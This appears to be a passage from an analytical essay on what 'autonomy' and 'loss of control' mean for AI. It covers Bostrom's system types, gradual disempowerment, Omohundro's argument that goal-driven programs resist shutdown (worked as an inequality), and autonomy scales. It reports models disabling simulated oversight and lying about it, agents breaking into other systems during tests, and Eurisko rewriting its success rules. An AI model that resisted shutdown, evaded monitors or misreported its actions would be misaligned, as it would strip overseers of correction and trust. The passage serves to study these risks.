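| Sovereign | Pursue broad, long-term aims as it judges best | While they design it, and possibly never again |
| Tool | Perform a function when somebody runs it, as ordinary software does | Each time they use it |

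An oracle seems the safest because it has so little authority. As *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains, it can affect the world only through its user. Its power therefore depends on how well it can persuade the user. Suppose an oracle has no internet connection and no robot arms, and a company asks it how to make a new drug. It answers with a recipe that nobody at the company fully understands. If they follow it, they are carrying out a plan that the oracle devised. The oracle then has the same sort of influence as Wiener's Greek slave, even though its only authority was to answer.

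One proposed remedy is to let the oracle answer only yes or no. This makes manipulation harder, but the company loses most of what it wanted from the machine. The restriction reduces the machine's capability, as a technical lock does, while a rule against persuading people would reduce only its authority. Bostrom argues that rules alone may fail to contain a very capable machine, and that restrictions strong enough to contain it may make it much less useful.

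The pause between a genie's commands is reassuring only if the commands are small. People have many chances to reconsider if they give commands like "fetch the post", but "end the war" could keep the genie busy for years, during which it would be hard to tell from a sovereign. Bostrom considers ways to limit the damage, and *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the chapter, lists genies that show a preview of the outcome and genies that refuse commands with disastrous results. A preview adds oversight only if the person viewing it can understand it.

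Bostrom doesn't assume that more human authority is always safer. According to the same notes, an oracle could give its operator enormous power and offers only limited protection against a foolish operator. A sovereign that no longer takes orders can't be misused this way, but nobody can correct it either. Anyone who prefers an oracle is therefore trusting its operators.

The tool doesn't fit the scheme neatly because it is defined by how it works inside, rather than by how much authority people give it. People can turn an oracle into a genie by letting it act on its answers, but a tool is meant to be like ordinary software, which doesn't pursue goals. Bostrom argues that software which searches powerfully enough for solutions may behave like an agent, whatever its designers call it. For example, a program that searches for ways to finish a calculation sooner might find a plan that involves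 taking over other computers.

Participants in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online discussion of that chapter, asked whether a search process and a goal are the same thing. One replied that tools seem safer because people can see more of how they work. He or she was fairly sure that no agent would emerge inside a modern constraint solver, a program that looks for solutions that meet a list of conditions. This is reasonable for existing solvers, but it doesn't settle Bostrom's point, which concerns much more powerful searches that engineers may understand less well.

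Some later writers avoid the problem by definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) recommends building "Tool AI", which it defines as AI that is a controllable tool and not an uncontrollable rival. This definition makes the recommendation hard to object to, but it doesn't help an engineer find out whether a particular machine is controllable. The essay acknowledges that controllable things, such as chainsaws, can still hurt people.

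*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Bostrom's worry to politics. It considers a hypothetical superintelligent system with constitutional authority over one narrow matter, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers and periodically decide whether to renew the arrangement. The paper examines whether the limits on the system's authority could hold when it is so much more capable than the institutions that enforce them. It concedes that the constitution makes no difference if engineers can't align such a system with human aims.

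### Taking decisions and being handed them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The second condition makes this definition stricter than the absence of oversight. An undersea robot out of contact with its ship is outside anyone's control, but the crew can regain control by waiting for it to surface.

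Other definitions are looser. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which might be true temporarily because nobody had thought of one yet. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes a fault that engineers repair within hours. None of these definitions requires that the machine have no maker, user or owner.

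Control could be lost in two main ways. A system may make decisions that nobody delegated to it, or people may hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The 2026 safety report calls these active and passive loss of control and concentrates on the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for both. It adds that people might also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly independent system.

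The safety report lists three requirements for the active route. The system must be able to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving its monitors or copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use those abilities harmfully. And people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, which depends partly on its permissions and its access to other systems.

The report thus separates capability from authority and adds propensity, which neither covers. In April, the invoice program described earlier was able to redirect a supplier's payments, but it had no permission to do so, and nobody was watching it. Propensity concerns whether the program would redirect them.

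People can give a system a harmful propensity by instructing it to escape its controls, out of malice or because they believe it deserves freedom. The report explains that experts more often worry about misalignment, where a system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a different goal from the one the researchers chose, but one that worked equally well in training. Samuel could fairly say that this machine had no will, but its goal did not come entirely from its programmers.

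The evidence for dangerous propensities was weaker. The report describes models that disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about their actions. But the researchers had given them a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", so the experiment is better evidence of the models' capabilities than of how they would behave under ordinary instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes such work as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

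The safety report likewise judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for as long as these scenarios require. It dates from February 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Some of the experts it surveys think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others think human extinction is a plausible outcome.

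### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the passive route. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system plots against them.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people more because they can't run without human work than because people vote and shop. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending, which largely depends on wages, makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey orders.

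If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work, a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments will face similar pressure from rival countries. Managers and ministers will therefore hand over one decision after another, and they may have a good reason each time.

The harm comes later, when a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need of educated, contented citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. If its police and army are also automated, protests put less pressure on it. One institution also can't easily make up for the failure of another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, people have an income again, but they rely for it on a state that now needs them less.

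Throughout this process, people may keep their formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues imagine countries where humans "nominally maintain sovereignty" and still vote, while AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and carry out the policies. Each system may follow its instructions correctly, and none needs a will of its own, so Samuel's description would fit them all.

In this scenario, capability rises first, then people grant the machines more authority, and oversight shrinks because the machines make too many decisions, too fast, for anyone to check. Parliament could still vote to withdraw the machines' permissions, but the country could no longer manage without them. The finance director with the invoice program could hire another clerk within weeks, while a country that had automated its courts and tax offices, and stopped training people to run them, might need decades to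 train replacements.

Kulveit and colleagues go further at one point and suggest that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves". The rest of their argument doesn't need machines without legal owners, but such machines would help them answer the awkward question of who is spending the money. If human shareholders own all the machines, the economy still serves human wishes, though perhaps those of very few people. That would be a concentration of power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want to describe power passing to the AI systems. For this they need either owners who can no longer understand or direct what their machines do, or machines with no owners. The first is more plausible, and it is close to the position of Wiener's factory owner.

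*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, identifies another assumption, uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while machines were still bad at some essential jobs, the people who did those jobs would keep their bargaining power, and the handover might stop partway.

The scenario is also hard to test early. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion, so a prosperous decade for workers wouldn't be evidence against the scenario. Meanwhile, they propose measuring, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. If those figures stayed low while AI became much more capable, their prediction about competitive pressure would look doubtful.

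### The case for not building them

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, propose avoiding some of these dangers by not building fully autonomous agents. They define these agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints".

They place fully autonomous agents at the top of a five-level scale. At the bottom, a model produces text that has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the next three levels, its output determines first which path the program takes, then how it uses a software tool, then which steps it takes and when it stops. At the top, the model writes and runs new code. A column headed "Who's in Control?" lists the human at the bottom and the system at the top. But the sample code for the top level starts from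 a user's request, so even a fully autonomous agent has a user who tells it what to do, as well as a developer who built it.

Mitchell and colleagues use all three meanings of full autonomy. Their definition refers to a capability, writing and running code. Elsewhere they describe full autonomy as the condition "where all human control is ceded", which is about authority, and when they discuss safety they worry about reduced human oversight. A system can have the capability while lacking the authority and remaining under oversight. For example, a coding agent in a sealed test environment might write code but run it only after a programmer has read and approved each piece. This agent belongs at the top of the scale, because the description of that level mentions only creating and executing new code. However, the written definition may exclude it, because the agent stays within its constraints.

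In reply to people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of human-level abilities, Mitchell and colleagues argue that it should not have full autonomy and that people should always keep some control. An AGI could surely write and run code, so if they objected to that capability alone, they would have to oppose AGI altogether. Their argument must therefore rest on authority and oversight. The harms they list support this reading. For example, they imagine an agent with access to someone's phone calls and social media accounts that publishes intimate details without consent. The agent could do little damage if it had to ask before posting and its owner could refuse.

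Mitchell and colleagues single out code because developers at the lower levels decide which functions exist and can block the dangerous ones, while an agent that writes its own functions may create a way around a block that nobody foresaw. Letting agents write code could therefore lead to an unintended loss of oversight. This is Bostrom's concern about containment, applied to ordinary software. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often agents get around blocks this way. They collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, then reasoned about how each benefit and risk would change as agents moved up the scale. They found that more autonomy could bring benefits, for instance in efficiency and in help for disabled users, but they found no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy.

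AI-risk writers cite a false alarm in 1980 as a historical lesson. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared the warning systems and discovered the mistake. The computers had failed at their one task, so greater capability would have helped. They had no authority to launch anything, and people had enough time to check the warning. The incident is a good argument for continuing to require human approval to launch nuclear weapons, and that argument would be just as strong if the computers had been able to write their own code.

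## Where do the two sides answer different questions?

People who stress the role of the humans around a machine and people who warn that machines may escape human control rarely address each other by name. *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio in the journal *Minds and Machines*, is an exception. The article criticises two AI-risk writers, Steve Omohundro for his example of a chess robot that kills to avoid being unplugged and Roman Yampolskiy for his example of a machine told to make everybody happy. It cites Mindell's work on existing machines and applies the same approach to predictions about future ones.

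Johnson and Verdicchio blame public fear of AI on two mistakes. The first is confusion about "autonomy", which computer scientists use as a technical term but other people associate with human freedom. The second is "sociotechnical blindness", their term for the failure to notice the people who fund, design, launch, monitor and maintain AI. They count those people as part of any AI system. A share-trading program, for instance, achieves nothing without an exchange, companies that issue the shares and investors who want to make money.

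They define an autonomous machine as one that settles its course of action while its program is running, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention. A program that buys shares in the best company on the market qualifies, but one that prints the first hundred prime numbers doesn't, because its author fixed every step in advance. If two companies tie, a version that picks one by a rule or a random number is more autonomous than a version that asks its owner to choose.

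The two trading programs differ mainly in authority, since a tie-breaking rule takes only a line or two of code. Another of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples concerns capability. Once a garden-watering robot has a humidity sensor, its owners no longer have to switch it off after rain. Johnson and Verdicchio add that people pay less attention to a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and may not know which garden it is in. They treat weaker oversight as a likely result of autonomy, not as part of its definition.

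They then reassure the reader that such machines stay within limits. Their examples are a robot vacuum cleaner, which can't climb walls, and a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, which learned racial slurs from other users but didn't learn to use online banking. They conclude that these machines' behaviour is "in the control of the humans that design them".

"Control" has changed meaning here. Their own definition excludes intervention at run time, so the designers' control consists of limits they set beforehand. The invoice program described earlier had such limits too, but in April nobody could have stopped it from misdirecting a payment.

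### The knife in the robot's hand

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. He argues that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot will look for ways to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It will also rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors.

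Johnson and Verdicchio reply that a chess robot only has to move chess pieces. To stab someone, it would need an arm, sensors that locate the victim and software that handles a knife. In a companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, they ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" They argue that the robot's goal also came from a programmer, or from another machine that somebody had designed. They write that every such drive "can always be traced back to the choice of a human designer". This resembles Samuel's reply to Wiener in 1960.

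Omohundro could accept nearly all of this. In the paper that made the robot well known, Omohundro (2008) calls it dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully", which assumes a designer. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), which contains the passage Johnson and Verdicchio attack, attributes the rapid development of autonomous systems to military and economic pressures. Omohundro asks what a machine will do once people have given it a goal.

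Johnson and Verdicchio have a better case against his language. He describes the unplugging "from the chess robot's point of view" and compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath. Readers may well picture a machine with fears and grudges, which no chess program has and his argument doesn't require.

### Self-protection as arithmetic

Suppose a program estimates how many games each available action will win, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Somebody is coming to unplug it, and it can lock the door. Let

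- g be the number of further games it would win if it stayed on,
- q the probability that locking the door keeps it on,
- c the number of wins it would lose by spending time on the door.

Leaving the door open wins no more games, while locking it wins qg − c on average. The program therefore locks the door whenever

qg > c.

If g is 1,000, q is 0.1 and c is 5, then gq is 100, which is greater than c, so the program locks the door. The inequality has no term for who chose the goal. The result would be the same if the goal were to fold shirts, which is why Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extends the argument to "almost any simple goal". Similar reasoning favours getting more resources, making copies and preventing changes to the goal, because each can lead to more chess. He mentions that some critics have answered him by calling autonomy a "myth". Even if they are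 right that there are people behind every machine, the inequality still holds.

Designers could make the program subtract a penalty, h, for locking people out. It would then lock the door only if qg > c + h. A penalty of 200 wins is enough in this example, because 100 is less than 205. But if the program could win another 10,000 games, qg would rise to 1,000 and the program would lock the door. The penalty also covers only doors. Omohundro warns that simple remedies tend to produce the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

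The calculation also depends on his assumptions that the program has a model of the world in which a shutdown reduces its score, can take an action that would prevent the shutdown, and chooses actions by their estimated results. An ordinary chess program models only the board, so it can't represent being unplugged. The goal also has to be open-ended, because a program told to win one game and then stop would lose nothing if somebody unplugged it afterwards.

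Omohundro gives a reason to expect machines to choose in this way. In a 2008 talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources, whether engineers build a system from neural networks or theorem provers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use up petrol driving in circles. A machine able to rewrite its own code would have reason to remove these inconsistencies, and by a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising some measure of value.

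At most, this shows that an advanced machine would have consistent preferences, which could include a preference for letting people switch it off. Omohundro himself describes the drives as tendencies that operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them", so much depends on whether engineers can build in something that does.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy supposes that scientists build a machine far more intelligent than people and order it to "make all people happy". It might kill everyone, since no unhappy people would remain, or operate on every face to produce a permanent smile. The machine could do either without a drive to protect itself, because the harm comes from taking a human order literally.

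Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that a machine can use means nobody predicted to reach a goal set in advance. But *AI Anxiety* gives the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which made moves that surprised its creators. Those moves were harmless because they only placed stones on a board. The harm a machine can do by unforeseen means depends on the range of actions it can take, regardless of who set its goal.

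### Beyond the chessboard

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, puts this objection more sharply. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of options that designers let it consider. A chess program can't decide to rob a bank, however much computing power it has, because robbing a bank isn't a move in chess. The post concedes that a chess program with actions beyond the game, such as one in a military drone, could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes.

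In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio could reasonably assume narrow search spaces. They wrote that a robot can pull a trigger only if its program contains the relevant instruction, which a programmer or machine learning has put there. They also suggested that anyone who read a vacuum cleaner's code and found no operation for the square root of 2 could be sure the machine would never calculate it.

Neither point helps much with today's AI agents. Engineers train the underlying models on huge amounts of text and code, and nobody writes a separate instruction for each thing an agent might do. An agent that can type commands into a computer can try any command the computer accepts. When it does, the relevant instruction is in the software only because the agent has just written it. Nobody can list what a model will never do by reading through the billions of numbers it consists of.

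The chatbot example is outdated in the same way. An agent with a web browser can open a bank's website and log in if its owner has given it the password. The person who gives a machine the means to do harm can now be an ordinary customer who wants help with the bills.

Some of the limits still hold. Software without an arm can't stab anyone, and an agent without the password may be unable to log in. Learned agents also don't confirm everything in Omohundro's argument. They can have the wide range of actions it requires, but engineers don't usually give them an explicit score to maximise over the long run, and it is unclear how closely their behaviour resembles that of a system with one. During tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which went beyond the tasks people had in mind. This is a reason not to rely on a designer's intended limits, but it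 isn't evidence that the agents were protecting themselves.

Johnson and Verdicchio accept in *AI Anxiety* that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and add that switching it off will have worse consequences as people come to depend on it. Johnson and Verdicchio think the blame should fall on the people who released it.

Johnson and Verdicchio show the same concern in their response to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then injures a child. Matthias thought that nobody could fairly be held responsible for behaviour nobody could foresee. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the designers should have programmed the dog to avoid obstacles. They may be right about who is to blame, but people can be fully responsible for a machine and still be unable to stop it.

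### Two arguments in which a word shifts

Much of the dispute depends on two short arguments. Few people state either in full, but the steps are common. The first seems to show that there is nothing to worry about:

1. No machine works without people.
2. Loss of control requires a fully autonomous machine.
3. Therefore, loss of control is a myth.

Johnson and Verdicchio defend the first premise at length, and so does Mindell. The second premise resembles what the philosopher Michael Wheeler calls a "guiding intuition" in *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on AI ethics. The intuition is that an AI threatens human survival only when it is a fully autonomous agent. Wheeler doesn't call the danger a myth, however.

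The argument needs an unstated step, that a machine which depends on people isn't fully autonomous. That step is true if "fully autonomous" means that nobody designed, launched or maintains the machine, but loss of control doesn't require such a machine. Wiener's automated factory has an owner and can still bankrupt him. If "fully autonomous" means operating without oversight, loss of control does require full autonomy, but even if people built the machine, that doesn't show they can see what it is doing and stop it. No single meaning makes both the unstated step and the second premise true.

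One repair uses the same meaning throughout:

1. Whenever a machine could do serious harm, somebody can see what it is doing and stop it in time.
2. Loss of control requires that nobody can.
3. Therefore, no machine that could do serious harm is out of control.

This argument is valid, but its first premise is a factual claim about every dangerous machine, and a forgotten minefield is a counterexample. A more modest repair keeps the original premise and weakens the conclusion to say that loss of control isn't inevitable, because people decide what to build and where to use it. Johnson and Verdicchio similarly write that no future development is inevitable "simply from the nature of computation". This is true, but people often fail to prevent avoidable disasters, especially when many companies share the decision and none can decide for the others.

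The second argument leads to alarm:

1. This machine finishes long tasks unaided.
2. Fully autonomous machines are beyond control.
3. Therefore, this machine is beyond control.

Here too, an unstated step is that a machine which finishes long tasks unaided is fully autonomous. This is true if "fully autonomous" refers to capability, but the second premise is true only if it refers to absence of oversight. In January, for example, the invoice program could do its whole task unaided, but the clerk could still cancel every action. Definitions that combine the two meanings make the shift between them easy to miss.

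This argument has two possible repairs. One adds a prediction about people:

1. This machine finishes long tasks unaided.
2. When a machine does this reliably, people let it do more without asking and check it less.
3. In time they lose the ability to see what it is doing or to stop it.
4. Therefore, this machine will probably escape oversight.

Everything now depends on how people behave, which we can study by watching the companies that use such machines.

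The other repair adds a prediction about the machine. A sufficiently capable machine could end the oversight of its own work, for example by disabling a monitor or copying itself to a computer that nobody watches. Omohundro's inequality is an attempt to answer whether it would. He gives a reason why capability might lead to the absence of oversight, so his argument doesn't rest on confusing the two.

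### Goals of its own

Wheeler's fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience, which is more than a machine needs in order to work alone. This requirement is the possible fourth meaning of full autonomy, which concerns where an agent's goals come from.

Wheeler starts from the work of the philosopher Margaret Boden, who measures autonomy by three features of whatever directs a machine's behaviour:

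- how far the machine's own past experience has shaped it;
- how far it emerges from the machine's workings instead of from an outside design, as when simulated birds form a flock because each follows three simple rules about distance and speed;
- how far the machine can examine and change it.

All three come in degrees, and Wheeler thinks engineers can build machines with each of them. But he argues that a machine might have all three and still lack a life-plan of its own. He thinks the apocalyptic scenario looks plausible only if a superintelligent machine has such a plan.

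Omohundro's chess robot suggests otherwise. It has almost no autonomy of this kind, because it takes its goal from its designers and resists any change to that goal, including a proposal that it also play checkers. It is dangerous because it sticks so closely to that goal.

A machine can also change its goals without threatening anyone. Yampolskiy recounts the case of Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries and revise its own rules. Lenat often left it running overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved the problem by putting the code that measured its success where the program couldn't alter it. Eurisko had more autonomy of the fourth kind than the chess robot, but Lenat lost only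 a night's work.

The origin of a machine's goals therefore doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, but it does affect how well people can predict its behaviour. The other three meanings don't specify which of the available actions a machine will choose. If the owner wrote down the machine's goal, they can at least read it and look for mistakes. If training produced the goal, as with the agent that kept going to the coin's old position, there may be no text to read. And if the machine can revise its goals, an earlier check of them may be out of date.

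This is a reason to ask where a machine's goals come from, but as a separate question. Calling a machine "fully autonomous" because it sets its own goals invites people to assume that it is also competent, free to act and impossible to stop.

Wheeler raises the possibility that more autonomy of this kind would make machines safer. He discusses an Uber test car in Arizona that struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had left the car without automatic emergency braking because false alarms might have made it drive erratically. Wheeler suggests that a machine able to reflect on how its actions affect people and adjust its plans might avoid some such harms. He admits that its life-plan would have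 to include real concern for people, and somebody would need a way to check that it did.

### Tools, agents and normal technology

The word "agent" causes the same kind of misunderstanding. In an interview, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that it is a tool, since real agents act with forethought, intention and self-reflection. Both could be right, because Harari is describing what AI can do, while Margaryan is denying that it has a human kind of mind. Margaryan also writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", advice that would be unnecessary if calling something a tool guaranteed that people controlled it.

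In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue, more radically, that agency is something people ascribe to one another and to things, not a property of machines. They say companies may encourage the public to see software as an agent so that the software gets the blame when something goes wrong. They criticise Mitchell and colleagues for assuming that a machine can attain full autonomy. Their argument fits authority and oversight, which depend on the people around a machine, as with the invoice program. But whether that program's clerk can cancel a payment doesn't depend on whether anyone regards the program as an agent.

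These slips are less common in a more recent dispute. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, and rejects the habit of treating AI as a separate species. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. They write that AI is a tool people "can and should remain in control of", and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A critic may accept one part of that claim and reject the other, because "can" is factual and "should" is a recommendation.

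They also make testable claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to offer predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. If it is, they argue, drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse. Someone who expects AI to become abnormal can accept that conditional claim and still favour drastic measures.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about the future. Within two to ten years, it expects AI to start improving itself in a loop, and the resulting models to be capable enough to overturn their estimates of what AI can't do. If so, a limit that engineers measured on today's systems would be weak evidence about later ones. The paper doesn't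 claim that a machine must be out of control because it works alone.

The AI Futures Project also lists theses it rejects, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk. Control here means restrictions and monitoring that work even if a system is misaligned. The disagreement about control is therefore partly about oversight, specifically whether people can keep seeing and stopping the actions of a system that is much more capable than they are and has different aims.

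Some of the wording is still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and the AI Futures Project describes their position as somewhere between "meaningless" and "impossible". These objections differ, because a better definition could fix an unclear concept but couldn't make an impossible thing possible. The word "normal" may also cause confusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, predicts that people will misinterpret it, though constructively.

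The two groups later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agree that alignment is unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone. They also agree that AI systems shouldn't autonomously control critical systems, which is a limit on authority, and that independent auditors should examine developers' work. They still disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people will be able to control it.

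The table extends this comparison to Johnson and Verdicchio's older dispute with Omohundro. The middle column lists claims that both sides could accept without giving up their main positions.

| Subject | What both sides can accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | People design, fund and launch AI systems and bear responsibility for them | Whether those people will be able to correct a very capable system after launch |
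| Origin of goals | A goal that people supply can lead to harm if the machine has a wide enough range of actions | How often trained systems will resist a shutdown or pursue goals that nobody chose |
| Capability | AI could affect the economy on the scale of the internet | Whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within about ten years, and what lies beyond it |
| Authority | AI shouldn't autonomously control critical systems | How soon businesses and governments will hand important work to AI |
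| Oversight | Developers should be open about their work, and outsiders should audit it | Whether restrictions and monitoring are enough if alignment remains unsolved |
| Policy | Governments should track AI development and prevent self-improvement that nobody monitors | Whether drastic measures would prevent a disaster or do more harm than good |

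## How do scales of autonomy mix the three meanings?

Engineers have rated machines by their autonomy since the 1970s, usually on a single scale from none to full. Moving up one level may mean that the machine can do more, needs fewer approvals, or reports less to people about what it does. Two machines at the same level can therefore differ in ways that matter greatly to the people near them.

### The ten levels of 1978

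Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying undersea vehicles and the mechanical arms that people operate from the surface. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale's levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended the levels to provide it.

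Their laboratory was then working on an arm that could take a nut off a bolt at the press of a button. After each half-turn, the arm pulled on the nut and kept turning if it met resistance. For the person in charge of such an arm, the ten levels work as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job after the person has made every decision | |
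| 2 | Works out the options | Capability: it has to find them |
| 3 | Also suggests one, which the person may ignore | Capability: it has to compare them |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Very little, since the person still decides |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Who does the work; the person still decides |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | Authority: it no longer needs approval |
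| 7 | Does the whole job, then always tells the person | Oversight: the news comes too late for a veto |
| 8 | Tells the person only if asked | Oversight: the person has to ask |
| 9 | Tells the person only if it decides to | Oversight: asking no longer guarantees an answer |
| 10 | Also decides whether to do the job at all | Authority: it chooses its own jobs |

The lower levels cover capability only in that they specify which parts of the job the computer does. None of the ten levels measures how well the computer does them, so an arm that always picks the wrong bolt could be at level 10, well above a computer that gives excellent advice at level 3.

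Authority changes most clearly between levels 5 and 6, where the operator's silence begins to count as consent. The arm does the same work at levels 7 to 9, which differ only in what the computer reports to the operator. Because this part of the scale covers only the computer's own reports, an operator with a separate camera on the arm could see everything at level 9, and one whose computer sent false reports could be badly misinformed at level 7.

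On the ladder, people also always stop approving a machine's actions before they stop hearing about them, so there is no level for a machine that must get approval before acting but works where nobody can see it. The invoice program was in that position in April. Cases like this support Bradshaw and colleagues' objection that the levels are not consistently ordered.

### One ladder becomes four

Sheridan helped revise the scheme two decades later. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each.

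In air traffic control, for example, radar detects the positions of two aircraft and software predicts that they will pass too close to each other. A controller or a computer then chooses which aircraft should turn, and the instruction goes out. A control centre could automate the radar and the prediction almost completely while leaving the choice of turn to a controller. The single low number that centre would get on the 1978 ladder would not show how much of the work its computers do.

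Parasuraman and colleagues kept ten levels for the function of choosing an action but changed some of the wording. At level 6, the person originally had "plenty of time" to stop the computer but now has a restricted time to veto the action. A veto period of half a second would satisfy the new wording, although nobody could use it. At level 10, the computer now acts autonomously and ignores the human.

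They also proposed that designers choose a level by first asking how it would affect the people involved, for instance whether it would overload them or leave them unaware of what was going on. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Checking the machine's performance separately is better than leaving it out. But the scale for decisions still includes whether people are told what the machine has done, so it combines authority and oversight.

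### The Pentagon's advisers give up on levels

By 2012 the American military had paid for several studies of levels of autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using such levels as a roadmap for developing its machines. The Board complained that competing definitions had wasted time and money, and that levels drew attention to the computer even though results depended on how the computer and its operator worked together. It also objected that levels imply a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, but a drone might fly itself to an area and then need a person to decide what to look at.

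The Board recommended replacing levels with a framework of three facets, which a Pentagon official repeated to industry three years later. One facet is the "cognitive echelon", which Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, explains as the scope of control. A pilot and a mission commander control different things, so designers should say which decisions each of them shares with a computer. They should also say how the division changes during a mission and what drawbacks each choice has elsewhere in the system. This takes more work than picking a number, but the answers are more useful to the machine's operator.

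The Board gave this advice while supporting greater use of autonomy. In *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, Murphy and Shields (2012), the co-chairs of the Board's task force, say they were assigned to look for more aggressive uses of autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) reports their conclusion that the military was making too little use of it. The Board thought the word "autonomy" was part of the trouble because it called up images of computers "making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action", according to a passage Erwin quotes in *Expert advice to Pentagon*.

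The Board defines autonomy much more modestly, as a capability that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". The first part of this definition concerns capability, while the boundaries are limits on authority.

In one sentence of the same report, the Defense Science Board denies that any system is fully autonomous, and adds that the same is true of soldiers and other members of the armed forces. Mindell quotes this sentence against full autonomy. The comparison shows that the Board was denying authority rather than capability, since a trained soldier can do most of a soldier's work unaided but lacks the authority to choose which wars to fight.

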